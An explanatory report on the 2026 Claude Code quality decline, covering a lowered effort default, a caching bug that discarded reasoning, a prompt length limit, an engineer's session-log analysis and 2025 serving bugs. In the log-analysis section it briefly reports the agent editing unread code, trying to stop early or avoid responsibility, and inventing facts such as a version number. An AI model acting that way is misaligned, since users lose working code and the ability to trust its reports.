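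The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers also cache recent conversations, meaning that they store work already done on the text, and delete the stored copy after a period of inactivity. A user who returned after an hour would therefore have to wait while the servers processed everything again. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to shorten that wait by removing old reasoning first. This is what happened instead:

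1. A user left a session for more than an hour and came back.
2. Claude Code told the interface to keep only the latest block of reasoning, as intended.
3. The instruction stayed on, so every later request in that session discarded all but the latest block again.
4. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current job disappeared.

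The model still had a record of its edits, but less and less of the reasoning behind them. Users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cached copy differ from the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was a line in the system prompt that told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it for the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April because the model tended to be wordy. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April.

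xAI gave no figures for its ablations of Grok's prompt, so 3% is an improvement, but it is still hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of runs or explain whether the drop is in percentage points. It also says the line did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", which suggests an interaction between instructions.

### Two experiments that hid the bug

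The three changes overlapped only briefly:

| Dates in 2026 | Medium effort by default | Reasoning deleted | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | In sessions left idle | No |
| 7–9 April | No | In sessions left idle | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Two users in early April could easily have had different problems, depending on their settings and whether they took long breaks. In the fourth period, none of the three problems was active, at least for users who had installed the fix. Anyone looking for a single cause would have found no date that matched all the complaints.

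Anthropic began investigating in early March. It had the code, the weights and the request data, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public.

The caching bug was especially hard to find. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments then hindered the search. One was an internal experiment with message queuing on Anthropic's servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested a public build. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

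An automated test that opens a new session and works until the task is done will never trigger a bug that occurs only after an hour's break. Some users routinely take such breaks. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic says that users' feedback and reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible. It also tested its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

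### What 6,852 session files could show

The most detailed outside evidence appeared in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects the account that filed it to Stella Laurenzo, the senior director at the chip company. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis, and benvanik posted it with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data", so the logs seem to come from one engineer's work.

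The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April:

| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts of recorded actions are good evidence that the agent had started to edit code without reading it first. The count from a script that detected the agent trying to stop early or avoid responsibility is much weaker evidence. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the engineer had written it in response to that behaviour.

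The dates don't fit Anthropic's explanation very well. By the week of 16 February, the agent was already down to 2.8 reads per edit, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The logs end six days after the caching bug appeared and two weeks before the length limit was introduced. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the symptoms as a close match for the three causes, but most of the fall in reads per edit must have had another cause.

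Several things could explain the change. Opus 4.6 was released in February, so the earliest sessions presumably ran on an older model. The engineer's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to sometimes ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. An agent may well read fewer files per edit on a different kind of job.

The analysis attributed the decline to reduced reasoning, and noted that the text of the model's reasoning had disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that this change only hid the reasoning, and that the model was still doing it. After such a change, a log contains a signature, which is an encrypted version of the reasoning. According to McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, only Anthropic has the key to decrypt it.

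The analysis instead estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of the signatures. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated length of a typical block of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March. The estimate fell steeply before Anthropic lowered the default effort and barely moved afterwards.

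Cherny attributed the February drop to adaptive thinking, a feature that came with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason. At the time, he thought it generally worked better than a fixed allowance for reasoning. After users sent him examples, he reported that one user's requests had all gone out at high effort, yet the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service. It was right on the turns where it reasoned at length. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user replied that this helped enormously, but the user who had supplied the examples said it didn't help.

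The report of 23 April doesn't mention adaptive thinking, which may have been a fourth cause. That cause would lie partly in the weights, since the model was choosing when to reason. Willison's verdict that "the models themselves were not to blame" is fair for the three causes Anthropic named, but it may not hold for everything users noticed.

### The same weights on faulty servers

Anthropic had been through something similar the previous year, with faults in a different place. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude:

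- From 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at the worst point on 31 August, after a change in how Anthropic balanced the load. A user whose request had gone to the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent there again.
- A faulty configuration on some of Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
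- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, affected the step that selects the most probable tokens. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, and the selection was sometimes completely wrong.

The compiler bug is the clearest example of an answer changing while the weights stay the same. Suppose the network gives the right word, "box", a probability of 0.7 and "basket" 0.2. If the selection step drops "box" from its list, the user will probably read "basket".

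We can write this as

$$y_t\sim S(w,c_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the model's output at step $t$, $w$ is the weights, $c_t$ is the context and $S$ is everything that serves the model, including the chips, the compiler and the rule for picking a token. The 2025 bugs changed $S$. In 2026, the caching bug and the length limit changed $c_t$, which the harness assembles, and the effort default changed a setting that the harness sends along with it. Throughout both episodes, $w$ could stay exactly as it was.

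Anthropic had overlooked this in an earlier denial. When users complained about Claude 3, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied in a comment, quoted by Willison, that every server loaded the same unchanging file and that he saw nowhere "where drift could happen". The file may never have changed, but by 2025 Anthropic was running its models on three kinds of chip, each with its own software.

The 2025 bugs also escaped Anthropic's evaluations, overlapped, and produced contradictory complaints. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so even Anthropic couldn't see everything. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Such tests are a sensible way to catch a misconfigured chip, but they wouldn't necessarily use Claude Code or include a session left idle.

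### Comparing the product with the interface

The programming interface is a natural control here, as it was for ChatGPT's forbidden names. A fault that appears only in Claude Code is probably in the harness, while one that also appears in the interface is probably in the model or the servers. The two episodes fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the first incident, lists the interface among the affected services, along with Claude Code and the Claude website.

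For 2026, however, outsiders have only Anthropic's statement that the interface was unaffected. Anthropic published no scores for it over those weeks. The statement also means less than it seems to, because the lower effort setting and the instruction to delete reasoning both went through the interface, which carried them out. Products built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, had the same trouble, and a developer who had sent the same requests would have had it too.

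Anthropic also wrote in its report, "We never intentionally degrade our models". This is consistent with the rest of the report only if "models" means the weights, because Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, accepting slightly worse results in return for speed. To a subscriber, the effect was a worse Claude. Many users suspected that the real motive was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes. Both can be true, and nobody could tell from request logs why someone chose a setting.

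Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models doesn't show a sudden decline in Claude Code.

A regular test by an independent group would be better, and one already existed. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a daily run of Claude Code on programming tasks, which the organisers started because of the 2025 bugs. The difficulty is the number of tasks needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two versions that each solve about a share $p$ of their tasks, at the usual 5% level, a tester needs roughly

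$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

attempts with each version. For a drop of three percentage points from around 50%, that is about 4,400. A tracker that ran 50 tasks a day would take almost three months to collect them, and the length limit lasted four days. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number, but probably not enough. The tracker also always uses the latest release and the latest model, so on 16 April it would have changed the model and the prompt together.

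### Records that would let outsiders check

Small declines are so hard to measure that outsiders would do better with records of what changed. Claude Code has a public version history, Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), and Anthropic's executives pointed to it when they first answered the complaints. Its entries for 16 April list dozens of changes, including a new colour theme and a fix for how links wrap, but they omit the length limit, the instruction that made the agent worse at coding.

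A dated copy of every system prompt would fill that gap and settle a smaller dispute. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limit, and that the user's workaround improved the results. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround targeted five faults at once. With both versions of the prompt, anyone could check whether the old line was still there, then run the same tasks with and without it.

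Request logs would reveal more than either. The 16 April additions included an option to record the full text of each request and response. With such logs in March, users could have seen the effort setting change and probably also the repeated instruction to discard reasoning. Logs would also let users check which model did the work. According to InfoQ, users complained that Claude Code was sending tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected.

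| Claim | Record that would test it | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort fell on 4 March | Logged requests from before and after | Users |
| Claude Code deleted reasoning on every turn | Logged requests from a session left idle | Users |
| The length limit lowered quality | Both prompts, plus the evaluation and its results | Anthropic, unless it publishes them |
| The interface was unaffected | Scores on fixed tasks, run through the interface throughout | Anyone who started in time |
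| Requests went to the wrong servers in 2025 | The server and software version behind each answer | Anthropic |

Users can confirm from their logs that the harness sent the same request on two days. But if the answers got worse, the logs can't show whether the cause was new weights, a different chip or a faulty compiler, because they don't record what happens on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could attach an identifier for the weights and serving software to every answer, which would at least show users when either had changed. An auditor would still need access to the servers to check that the identifiers were accurate.
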